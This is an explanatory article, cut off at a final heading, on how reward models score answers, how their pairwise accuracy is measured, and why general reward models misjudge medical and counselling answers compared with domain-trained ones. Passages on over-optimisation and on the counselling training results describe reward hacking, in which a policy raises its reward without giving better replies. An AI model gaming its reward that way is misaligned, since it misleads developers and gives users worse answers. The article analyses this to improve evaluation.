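# Why general reward models misjudge medical and other specialist answers, and what small private datasets can do about it

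## How a reward model judges an answer and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers of chat assistants need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Instead, they collect comparisons in which people or other judges pick the better of two answers, and train the reward model to predict those picks. They then use its scores to select among an assistant's answers or to train the assistant further. The second use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped produce assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

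Most reward models are general, meaning that their training comparisons come mainly from everyday chat, coding, reasoning and safety. Answers in medicine, counselling and other expert fields are harder to judge, because the worse of two answers may be fluent, polite and wrong in a way that only a specialist notices. A domain reward model learns wholly or partly from comparisons in one such field, which are often few and private. Testers use accuracy to measure how badly general models do without these comparisons and how much a few thousand would help, but the figure depends heavily on how they built the test.

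### One medical pair, from question to score

*UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a large collection of medical questions with graded answers and shows one comparison in full. The question asks which genetic changes cause fragile X-associated tremor/ataxia syndrome, an inherited disorder that affects movement and thinking, mostly in older adults. Both answers name the same gene, FMR1, and the same fault, a repeated stretch of DNA that has grown to between 55 and 200 copies. Answer A then explains how surplus RNA from the gene may poison cells. Answer B also gives a mechanism but spends more of its length on symptoms. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that supplied the first round of labels, gave A 5 out of 5 and B 4, remarking that B could connect the genetics to the symptoms more directly. These scores make A the "chosen" answer and B the "rejected" one, and the question with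 its two answers is called a preference pair.

A typical reward model scores A and B separately. It reads the question with A and outputs a number, then reads the question with B and outputs another. Developers build it from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, developers often replace the backbone's last layers, which would normally predict the next word, with a single linear layer that has one output. Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

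Suppose the scores come out at 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. A is ahead, so the model agrees with the label. To turn the two scores into a probability, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the question and r the score. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69: the model predicts that a judge would pick A about 69 times in 100. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled outcome:

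$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss for this pair is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, with 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B, the probability of the labelled outcome would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. During training, each pair pushes the scores with a strength equal to one minus that probability, so the reversed pair would push more than twice as hard (0.69 against 0.31). Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore affect training most, which is useful unless the label is wrong.

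The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A score of 1.2 is therefore not a grade on a fixed scale. It also doesn't show that an answer is safe, because when both answers to a question are dangerous, one will still score higher.

### Scalar models, written verdicts and rubrics

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. A generative judge is a language model that receives the question, the answers and instructions, then writes its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. Any capable language model can do this without special training. Users can ask it to compare answers directly or to rate each one alone, and the choice affects the result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tried both methods on every generative judge and reported the better result for each.

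Rubric graders score an answer against a list of weighted criteria. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark about the meetings where cancer specialists discuss a patient, uses this method for its training reward. A judge model grades each response on several rubrics, and a formula adds up the results: 0.40 times a grade for the conclusion, 0.25 times a grade for the decisions, and 0.35 times the decisions grade multiplied by a consistency grade. A small bonus rewards correct format. A low consistency grade therefore lowers the third term even when the decisions are good. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a rubric score refers to a stated standard, but the grader applying that standard is usually a language model with errors of its own.

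Neither scalar models nor generative judges are consistently more accurate. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on the same pairs of replies from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy. The best scalar model picked the better reply in 86.5% of pairs and the best generative judge, GPT-4o-mini, in 83.7%, while weaker models of both kinds scored around 70% or below.

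### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy, the language model being scored, writes several answers to one question, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues applied this to medical exam questions. Their eight-billion-parameter policy averaged 75.2% with a single answer, 78.3% with a majority vote over several samples, and 78.7% when their reward model chose. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the reward model still improved on a single answer, from 84.6% to 85.6%, but the majority vote did better at 86.5%, perhaps because the larger policy had become too capable for the reward model to judge well.

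The other use is training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models can also create new preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues had their policy write five answers to each of 100,000 instructions. For open-ended instructions, they labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, then trained the policy on these pairs. Misjudgements can do more harm in training than in selection, where each one spoils a single reply, because errors that recur across many questions can become part of how the policy answers.

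### Pairwise accuracy and its margin of error

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the judge favours the answer labelled as better. Random guessing gives 50%. The margin doesn't affect the result, so a scalar model that scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4 gets the same credit as one that scores them at 0.41 and 0.40.

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

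$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 68% on 500 pairs, the margin of error is 4.1 points, so the interval runs from about 64% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, but specialist test sets are often smaller than 500. The "hard" part of Zhang and colleagues' medical test has 196 pairs. Their reward model scored 73.5% on it, and FsfairX, a general scalar model built on Llama 3, scored 70.4%. The difference of about three points amounts to six pairs, and the margin of error on each score is more than six points.

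When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree help show which model is better, so comparing them on those pairs is more informative than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If these two models had disagreed on 30 pairs, chance alone would typically have given one of them a net lead of five or six.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often are not. The counselling test in *PRMB* has 6,948 pairs, which would put the margin on the best model's 86.5% below one percentage point. But the whole benchmark comes from 118 counselling cases of six sessions each, and replies to the same client resemble one another, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

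### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Much of a reward model's accuracy score depends on which pairs of answers the test's builder chooses, and this often matters more than sampling error. Pairs are easy to judge when one answer is strong and the other poor, and hard when both are plausible. The results of FsfairX show how much the choice of pairs can affect the score.

| Pairs | How the builders made them | FsfairX accuracy |
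|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, Chat | Mostly replies from a strong model against a much weaker one, or top-rated against low-rated replies | 99.4% |
| Lambert and colleagues, Chat Hard | Replies with similar ratings, and rejected replies that look good but answer a different instruction | 65.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Easy | GPT-4 against weaker models such as Mixtral-8x7B | 92.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Hard | Answers with the highest and nearly the highest scores | 70.4% |
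| Zhang and colleagues, Length | A larger Llama 3 model against a smaller one, with answers of equal length | 67.2% |

FsfairX would score about 82% on a medical test made of equal numbers of Zhang and colleagues' easy and hard pairs, but about 73% if the test had nine hard pairs for every easy one. Saying that a reward model is "80% accurate on medicine" therefore means little without describing the rejected answers.

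Some methods of building medical preference pairs tend to produce pairs that are easy to tell apart. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), the chosen answer is a physician's real reply, and the rejected one comes from a small language model told to answer as a non-expert. A filter removes pairs whose replies are too similar. An optional second filter keeps only pairs in which the physician's reply leads by a set amount on a composite score that includes the density of medical terms. This method saves a great deal of expert time, but a reward model could do well on such pairs by learning to spot medical vocabulary.

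*PRMB*, by contrast, uses the counsellor's original words as the chosen replies. Its rejected replies contain small deliberate faults, such as a hint of judgement or a failure to listen, meant to be visible only to an expert. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and agreed with the label on 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

A test is harder when the judge must compare the best answer with several others instead of one. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 49 everyday scenarios, counts a success only when the judge places the best answer above every competitor. *PRMB* uses the same rule with four competitors, and its top scalar model drops from 86.5% on pairs to 67.0%. If that model's errors were independent, 86.5% accuracy on each of four comparisons would give a score of only about 56%. The higher actual score suggests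 that its errors cluster on particular questions, though the calculation is rough because the two parts of the test use different rejected replies. Guessing would score 20% with four competitors and 50% on pairs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The ranking of the models also changes. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general language model used as a judge, scored only 78.0% on pairs, but its 73.4% against four competitors was the best result of any model. The score against four competitors is more relevant for anyone who plans to pick one answer out of several.

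### When the test resembles the training data

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a held-out part of a preference dataset. This shows whether the model has learned that dataset, but not how well it will do elsewhere, because the data people use it on can differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute distribution shift in preference data to differences in prompts, response style and labelling procedure.

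The qualities of a good answer depend on the question. When a chat user asks what causes headaches, annotators favour a full, friendly, well-organised list. But when a 70-year-old who takes a blood thinner reports a new headache after a fall, the better answer is short and tells her to get urgent assessment, since she may be bleeding inside her skull. A reward model trained only on the first kind of question may still score the list higher.

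A reward model can also lose accuracy on new data when the profession stays the same. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset of helpfulness preferences and tested them on others, using labels from a weaker model instead of human labels. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but lost substantial accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data, though both datasets consist of general assistant conversations.

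### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

General reward models are usually compared on two public tests from the Allen Institute for AI. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Its core set has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). The leading models soon scored so well that the ranking was no longer useful. In the experiments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores among the top models correlated with worse results after RLHF.

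RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Outside one small section, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The six sections cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally correct and a good judge should score them alike. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the older test. The highest score Malik and colleagues reported was 84.1%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 1,763 of the benchmark's cases in its experiments.

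The benchmark's scores predict a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 sampled answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, and the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. The link was weak for PPO training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality, and some high scorers did badly because the model they were built on had a different training history from the policy's. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training a policy from the Tulu 3 series, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

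None of the six sections of RewardBench 2 is medical, and a high rank on it does not guarantee good judgement in a specialist field. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but picked the better counselling reply in 73.1% of the pairs in *PRMB*. The scalar model that came first on *PRMB*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, scored 86.5% there and 72.8% on RewardBench 2.

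## How much accuracy general reward models lose on specialist answers

General reward models are less accurate on specialist answers than domain reward models, but the gap varies widely between studies. In medicine, a domain model beat a general one of the same size by 4.5 percentage points. In counselling, the gap ranged from about 10 to 40 points, depending on the general model. These figures probably overstate the domain models' advantage, because each domain model was trained and tested on pairs from the same source.

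### How 1,000 medical pairs became 777

The medical figure comes from UltraMedical, whose questions Zhang and colleagues took from ten sources, including licensing exams, research abstracts and patients' messages to doctors. For about 100,000 of the questions, they collected answers from eight language models and had GPT-4 grade them. The eight answers to each question make 28 pairs. Dropping pairs with equal grades left about 1.8 million for training a reward model. The researchers added three general datasets so that the model would also learn about chat, safety and reasoning.

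Medical RewardBench is a held-out test of 1,000 answer pairs, 100 from each source. Clinicians, graduate students and researchers checked GPT-4's choices. According to the *Supplementary Material for UltraMedical*, their screen showed the question, both answers, and GPT-4's grades and comments. They voted for the answer that was more accurate, useful and safe, and were told not to favour an answer for being longer. They could skip a pair if they lacked the knowledge to judge it or if the question was faulty.

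The check removed 223 pairs and left 777. (Zhang and colleagues report removing about 233, which doesn't match their own totals.) The reviewers disagreed with GPT-4 on 163 of the remaining pairs, which make up the Human subset and are labeled with the reviewers' choice. They agreed with GPT-4 on the other 614, which make up the Easy, Hard and Length subsets.

This favors any reward model that has learned to predict GPT-4's choices, because on those 614 pairs GPT-4's choice is always the right answer. The medical reward model learned from 1.8 million of GPT-4's choices. The reviewers might also have disagreed with GPT-4 more often if they had voted before seeing its grades.

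### The same reward models on general and medical pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared their reward model with four general ones on the medical pairs and on RewardBench. The medical average weights the four subsets equally.

| Reward model | Easy (238 pairs) | Hard (196) | Human (163) | Length (180) | Medical average | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 90.3% | 74.0% | 69.3% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 67.6% |
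| Eurus-RM-7B | 89.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 68.3% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| FsfairX | 92.9% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 67.2% | 76.0% | 85.3% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 95.8% | 72.7% | 74.9% | 70.6% | 78.5% | 87.1% |
| UltraMedRM-8B (medical) | 94.1% | 73.5% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 85.5% |

FsfairX scored 9.3 points lower on the medical pairs than on RewardBench. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as subject, so the drop can't all be attributed to the change of subject. UltraRM scored 7.5 points higher on the medical pairs. The medical reward model scored 5.0 points lower on them than on RewardBench, even though it had trained on pairs of this kind.

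Comparing two reward models on the same medical pairs is fairer. FsfairX and the medical model suit this comparison because both are scalar models with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone, and their RewardBench averages are almost equal. The medical model leads by 4.5 points, about half of FsfairX's fall. It leads PairRM, the best general model, by only 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues thought PairRM unsuitable for large-scale use because it reads two answers together and picks one, which is slow when there are many answers to rank.

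They also noticed that the reward models differ less on medical pairs than on RewardBench, and suggested that general models may be overfitting to general data. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the spread on RewardBench comes from UltraRM, which scored 56.0% on Safety and 62.4% on Reasoning (mainly mathematics and code). Without UltraRM, the general models' scores span 4.1 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on the medical test.

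### A lead of a few pairs

The gaps look smaller as counts. The medical model judged 633 of the 777 pairs correctly, PairRM about 620 and FsfairX 600. Compared with PairRM, the medical model got 12 more of the Length pairs right and 4 more of the Human pairs, but 4 fewer of the Easy ones. On the Hard pairs, it got one or two more right than PairRM and one fewer than UltraRM, so there is no sign that 1.8 million medical pairs helped it separate two strong answers.

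If the medical model and PairRM disagreed on 100 of the 777 pairs, chance alone would typically give one of them a net lead of about 10, so the actual lead of 13 or 14 is weak evidence that the medical model is better. Its lead of 33 pairs over FsfairX is stronger evidence, but 18 of those are Length pairs.

The paired answers in the Length subset are equally long, so a reward model can't succeed by favouring length. But it could still succeed by recognising the style of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger of the two models, which wrote the better answer in every pair. A chart in the *Supplementary Material for UltraMedical* shows that GPT-4 preferred the larger model's answer to the smaller one's in 65% of comparisons, so training could have taught the medical model to favour that style. Better medical judgement could also explain the gain. A test with answers from models that played no part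 in the training would help to separate the two explanations.

The Human subset is a better guide here because the reviewers disagreed with GPT-4 on every pair in it. The medical model beat PairRM by 4 pairs and FsfairX by 6, which is too few to mean much. All five reward models agreed with the reviewers on 69% to 77% of these pairs, even the medical model, which had been trained on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4's mistakes had followed a consistent pattern, the medical model would probably have learned and repeated it. Many of the mistakes may have been closer to random errors, which largely cancel out over 1.8 million pairs.

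### Counselling replies

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) found much larger gaps in counselling in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They built a dataset, PsyCoPref, from 26,483 client messages about topics such as anxiety, grief and family conflict. For each message, they picked four language models at random from a pool of 20 and prompted them to reply as a therapist.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded every reply from 1 to 5 on each of seven principles that the researchers had drawn up with experts in social work and psychiatry. Four are basic requirements: empathy, relevance to the client, clarity and the avoidance of harm. The other three, which come from counselling theory, are that a reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts, support their control over their decisions, and fit their stage of change. Someone who is still unsure about giving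 up drinking, for example, needs a different reply from someone who stopped six months ago. Each reply's overall score was the average of its seven grades.

For training, the researchers kept 34,329 pairs of replies whose scores differed by at least one point. For the test, they paired the best and worst of four replies to each of 3,291 other messages and kept the 2,324 pairs that met the same threshold. They dropped the other 967 messages (29%) because all four replies scored within less than a point of each other. The test is therefore easier than the choice a reward model usually faces in practice, where several replies may be of similar quality.

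| Judge | Kind | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | General reward model | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | General reward model | 69.2% | 0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | General reward model | 87.3% | 0.102 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | Prompted language model | 78.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted language model | 80.1% | – |
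| Gemma-2-9b-it | Prompted language model | 81.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Prompted language model | 88.2% | – |
| PsyCo-Llama3-3B-Reward | Domain reward model | 98.1% | 0.014 |
| PsyCo-Llama3-8B-Reward | Domain reward model | 97.8% | 0.016 |

All three general reward models ranked high on RewardBench at the time, yet the smaller Skywork model did little better than guessing. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.379. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25, so Skywork was often confident about the wrong reply. In training, such a reward model would push a policy firmly in the wrong direction.

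The loss depends heavily on which general preferences a reward model has learned. Zhang, Eack and Chen also trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset from Nvidia. The resulting model scored 81.7% on the counselling pairs, 24 points more than a general reward model of the same size from the same Llama family. Nemotron, the best of the three general reward models, also comes from the HelpSteer2 project.

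The medical and counselling studies used general reward models from 2024 or earlier. Later models can still do poorly on counselling, as the successor to the smaller Skywork model did on *PRMB*.

### Agreement with GPT-4o and agreement with therapists

The 98% figure measures how well the domain models predict GPT-4o's grades. To check those grades, Zhang, Eack and Chen hired two professional psychotherapists to judge 200 pairs from the dataset. One matched the labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. They agreed with each other on 174, or 87%.

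The domain models thus agree with GPT-4o more often than the two therapists agree with each other. If therapists would also match about 88.5% of the test labels, a domain model that matches 98% of them must agree with therapists on roughly 86% to 91% of pairs. Nemotron's agreement with therapists could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, depending on how much its errors, which make up 12.7% of pairs, overlap with the pairs where therapists reject the label. These results therefore don't show whether the domain models judge counselling better than Nemotron does. Finding out would take a few hundred test pairs labelled by therapists.

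The comparison with prompted language models is also uneven because the prompted judges weren't given the grading standard. GPT-4o's instructions for grading the replies included the principle to apply, but the judges received only the client's message, the two replies and a request to decide which was better. The domain models, by contrast, had 34,329 examples of the standard. Even so, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct matched 88.2% of the labels, about as many as the therapists did. Giving the judges the same seven principles would make the comparison fairer and might shrink the gap considerably.

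The domain models may also have learned to recognise which language model wrote a reply. The same 20 language models wrote the replies for training and testing, and replies from some of them lost far more often than replies from others. A reward model that had learned which styles tend to lose could use those styles to judge the test replies without closely considering the client.

### Adding counselling pairs to general data

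Developers rarely want a reward model that can judge only counselling, so Zhang, Eack and Chen added their pairs to HelpSteer2. With the eight-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy on the counselling test rose from 81.7% to 97.5%, and RewardBench accuracy rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.2%. With a three-billion-parameter backbone, RewardBench accuracy rose more, from 83.6% to 86.1%.

The combined dataset in these trials was also much bigger, which could have helped by itself. A second experiment removed that difference by giving each reward model 10,000 pairs.

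| Training pairs | Counselling test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 general | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| 5,000 general and 5,000 counselling | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3% | 74.5% |

Replacing half of the general pairs with counselling pairs raised the counselling score by 10 points without lowering the RewardBench score. Replacing the other half as well added almost nothing to the counselling score and lowered the RewardBench score by 15 points. The counselling score still measures agreement with GPT-4o, but the RewardBench score doesn't have this weakness, so its drop is clear evidence of the harm from leaving out general data.

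The researchers found that part of the RewardBench gain came from safety questions. When a user asked how to remove a spouse's appendix at home, the general reward model tended to score replies that offered help higher, but after training on counselling pairs it gave the higher score to a firm, sympathetic refusal.

### Medical images, and the case of law and finance

Judging medical answers often involves a scan or a photograph. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models that can read images as judges of medical answers. The researchers took questions from five public datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Clinicians then reviewed these questions, leaving 1,026 cases that covered 13 organs and body regions. For each case, the researchers sampled two answers from a pool of 12 models, and three general practitioners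 chose the better one on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

The best judge, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time. Qwen2-VL-72B reached 65.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 63.5%. Models built for medicine did worse: LLaVA-Med scored 54.8% and HuatuoGPT-Vision 55.6%, not far above guessing. Learning to answer medical questions evidently did little to help them judge other models' answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 difficult cases raised its score from 52.2% to 57.5% with one method and to 54.9% with another. The margin of error on each score is about three points, though Ding and colleagues call the improvement substantial.

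It is hard to know how much better a judge could do, because it is unclear how reliable the labels are. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, but this isn't evidence of reliability, since two of three doctors must always agree when there are only two options. Some of the reported scores are also hard to explain. GPT-4o's overall score of 52.1% is below the average of its scores for the separate organs, about 56%, and several of the organ percentages are impossible with the 80 cases listed.

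The models were all prompted language models from 2025 or earlier. Ding and colleagues didn't test them on a matching set of everyday pairs, so the scores show that judging medical images was difficult for these models, but not how much accuracy they lost between general and specialist work. None of the three test sets covers legal or financial advice, and the gaps of 4.5 points in medicine and 40 in counselling differ too much to support an estimate for contracts or investments.

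### When the reward model picks the answer

A few points of accuracy can matter a lot when a reward model is used to choose answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 14 policies on medical exam questions. They compared each policy's greedy answer, produced by taking the most likely next word at every step, with answers chosen from several samples by a majority vote, by their medical reward model, or by a model labeled "Gen.RM" in the results table. The discussion of the table doesn't name that model. The label most likely means a general reward model, since the column beside it is "UM.RM" for UltraMedical's own, but it could conceivably mean a generative one.

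| Policy | Greedy answer | Majority vote | Medical reward model | Gen.RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.6% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraMedical | 75.2% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned on UltraMedical | 84.6% | 86.5% | 85.6% | 85.4% |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gen.RM lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points compared with using no reward model, while the medical reward model raised it by 2.8. The samples must have included right answers, since majority voting and the medical model found them. Part of the drop may come from the sampling itself, because sampled answers are often somewhat worse than greedy ones. In that case, Gen.RM may have chosen about as well as a random draw, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the samples' average accuracy, which is needed to check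 this.

The same Gen.RM added three points when it chose among answers from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Its effect depended on which model wrote the answers, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

The medical model chose better than Gen.RM with all 14 policies and never did worse than the greedy answer. Gen.RM did worse than the greedy answer with eight policies, though in two cases by only a hundredth of a point. This is better evidence for domain training than the pairwise test, because an answer key, not GPT-4, determined which answers were right.

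The medical model still did worse than majority voting for nine of the 14 policies, so a developer could often do without a reward model on exam questions. But majority voting only works when matching answers can be counted, as with options A to D. Ten replies to a patient's message will all differ, so a developer needs some kind of judge to choose among them.

### Over-optimisation

Choosing the highest-scoring answer, or training a policy to score higher, can make answers worse. This is called over-optimisation. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers a developer samples, the more likely one of them has a fault that the reward model rewards.

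Suppose that one in ten of a policy's answers is confident, thorough and wrong, and that a reward model always scores these above sound answers. Suppose also that it ranks sound answers perfectly. If a tester draws two answers at random, both are sound in 81% of cases and the reward model is right. In 18% of cases one answer is wrong, and the reward model prefers it. In the remaining 1% both are wrong, and the result is a toss-up. Its pairwise accuracy is

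$$0.9^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 = 0.815$$

or 81.5%, which happens to be the medical reward model's share of correct choices over its 777 pairs. Now let the same reward model choose from N answers. It picks a wrong one whenever the N answers include at least one:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = 1 - 0.9^N$$

The user gets a wrong answer 10% of the time when there is only one answer, 19% when the reward model chooses between two, 34% with four and 65% with ten. Another reward model could have the same 81.5% accuracy but make mistakes only when comparing answers of nearly equal quality, and it would pick a good answer almost every time. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model makes errors, but it doesn't measure how serious they are or whether they follow a pattern.

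Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because each high score for a faulty answer trains the policy to write more like it, until it may write little else. The reward model is then scoring a mix of answers quite unlike its test set, so its measured accuracy no longer applies.

### Why accuracy only partly predicts training results

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy is a better predictor of how well it selects answers than of how well it works in PPO training. The medical and counselling studies suggest the same, although neither set out to test this.

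Zhang and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without needing a reward model during training. Their eight-billion-parameter policy averaged 75.9% on medical exams before DPO. The average rose to 77.3% after training on pairs of answers from several models, labelled by GPT-4, and to 77.5% after training on pairs of the policy's own answers, chosen by the medical reward model. With a related method called KTO, the averages were 76.7% using GPT-4's labels and 77.4% using the medical reward model.

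These gains are small, and they are weak evidence of the reward model's judgement. For exam questions, the reward model only picked which correct answer to use as the chosen one and which incorrect answer to use as the rejected one, with correctness set by the answer key. No answer key restricted its choices on open-ended questions, but exam scores don't measure performance on those.

Zhang, Eack and Chen also used their reward models to train policies. In each round of training, the policy wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 client messages, a domain reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy learned from these pairs through DPO. They compared this with ordinary DPO on the fixed PsyCoPref pairs. GPT-4o then judged each policy's replies against its own, first with no length limit and then with an instruction to keep replies about as long as GPT-4o's.

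| Policy | Wins against GPT-4o, no length limit | Wins with length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, before training | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3B, fixed pairs | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3B, repeated rounds with reward model | 69.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama 8B, before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 8B, fixed pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama 8B, repeated rounds with reward model | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Each policy was trained with a reward model of the same size. The smaller reward model was slightly more accurate on the test, at 98.1% against 97.8%, but its policy finished 18 points behind without a length limit and 31 points behind with one. Much of this gap must be due to the policies themselves, since a larger policy can learn more from the same feedback. Still, the result shows that the last few points of reward model accuracy are a poor guide to how well the policy will perform.

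With the length limit, the three-billion-parameter policy went from winning most comparisons to losing most, so part of the apparent progress came from longer replies. The best policy lost 10 points, about as many as the untrained version of the same model, so its improvement doesn't seem to depend much on length.

GPT-4o both supplied the labels for the reward models and judged the policies' replies, so a policy could have won by learning GPT-4o's preferences. To check this, the two therapists compared 200 pairs of replies, one from the best policy and one from GPT-4o. They agreed with GPT-4o's judgments in 82.5% of cases and preferred the trained policy overall, both with and without the limit. Without the limit, they found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's. This comparison is the best evidence in either study that a domain reward model can improve the replies users read.

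During training on the fixed pairs, the win rates of both policies rose and then fell. Zhang, Eack and Chen take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its reward without giving better replies. Training on the policy's own replies was steadier. Repeated rounds, in which the reward model scored new replies each time the policy had changed, worked much better than a single round. For this to work, the reward model has to stay accurate on replies that didn't exist when its developers tested it.

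## What chat preferences teach and why it misleads on specialist answers

A general reward model can misjudge a specialist answer for at least three reasons. It may have learned to reward surface features such as length, polish, confidence and agreement with the user, because these usually accompany good answers in chat. Its backbone may have too little medical knowledge to detect a clinical error. Or specialists may prefer answers that chat users rarely reward, such as a question back to the patient, an urgent referral or a two-line reply. The remedy depends on the cause. New preference pairs do little for a backbone that lacks knowledge of the drug in question, and a bigger backbone alone won't teach the model when a doctor should stop explaining and send someone to hospital. The evidence is strongest for surface features, though most of it comes from outside medicine.

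### A polished wrong answer and a plain right one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model uses only two features, each running from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = 1.0 \times \text{polish} + 0.4 \times \text{correctness}$$

A polished wrong answer has 0.9 for polish and 0.2 for correctness, so it scores 0.98. A plain right answer has 0.4 and 1.0, so it scores 0.80 and loses. To find the weight w on correctness at which the right answer wins, set its score above the other:

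$$0.4 + 1.0w > 0.9 + 0.2w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.625$$

Chat data may never push the weight that high. Suppose that in every chat pair the better answer leads by the same amount, d, on both features. Its lead in score is then

$$w_{\text{polish}}\,d + w_{\text{correctness}}\,d = (w_{\text{polish}} + w_{\text{correctness}})\,d$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how far the reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. If the two answers differ by the same amount on polish and correctness, this lead depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose a good chat answer has 0.9 on both features and a bad one has 0.4 on both. Weights of 1.0 for polish and 0.4 for correctness put the good answer 0.7 ahead, and so do the swapped weights. The two reward models therefore have the same loss and the same accuracy on held-out chat pairs of this kind, and a million more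 such pairs wouldn't show which model is better on specialist answers. In a specialist pair where the wrong answer is 0.5 higher on polish and 0.8 lower on correctness, the first model scores the wrong answer 0.18 higher, while the second scores the right answer 0.60 higher.

Chat preference data doesn't determine how much weight a reward model should give polish relative to correctness, so training probably favours whichever is easier to detect. That is polish, because it is visible in the text, whereas checking correctness requires knowledge of the subject.

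The same formula can represent the other two causes. If the backbone doesn't detect the clinical error, it might score the wrong answer's correctness at 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the weight on correctness would have to exceed 5 for the right answer to score higher. If specialists judge answers on something else, such as whether the reply gets the patient to hospital, the formula has no term for it, so no choice of weights will help.

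### What happens to the exceptions

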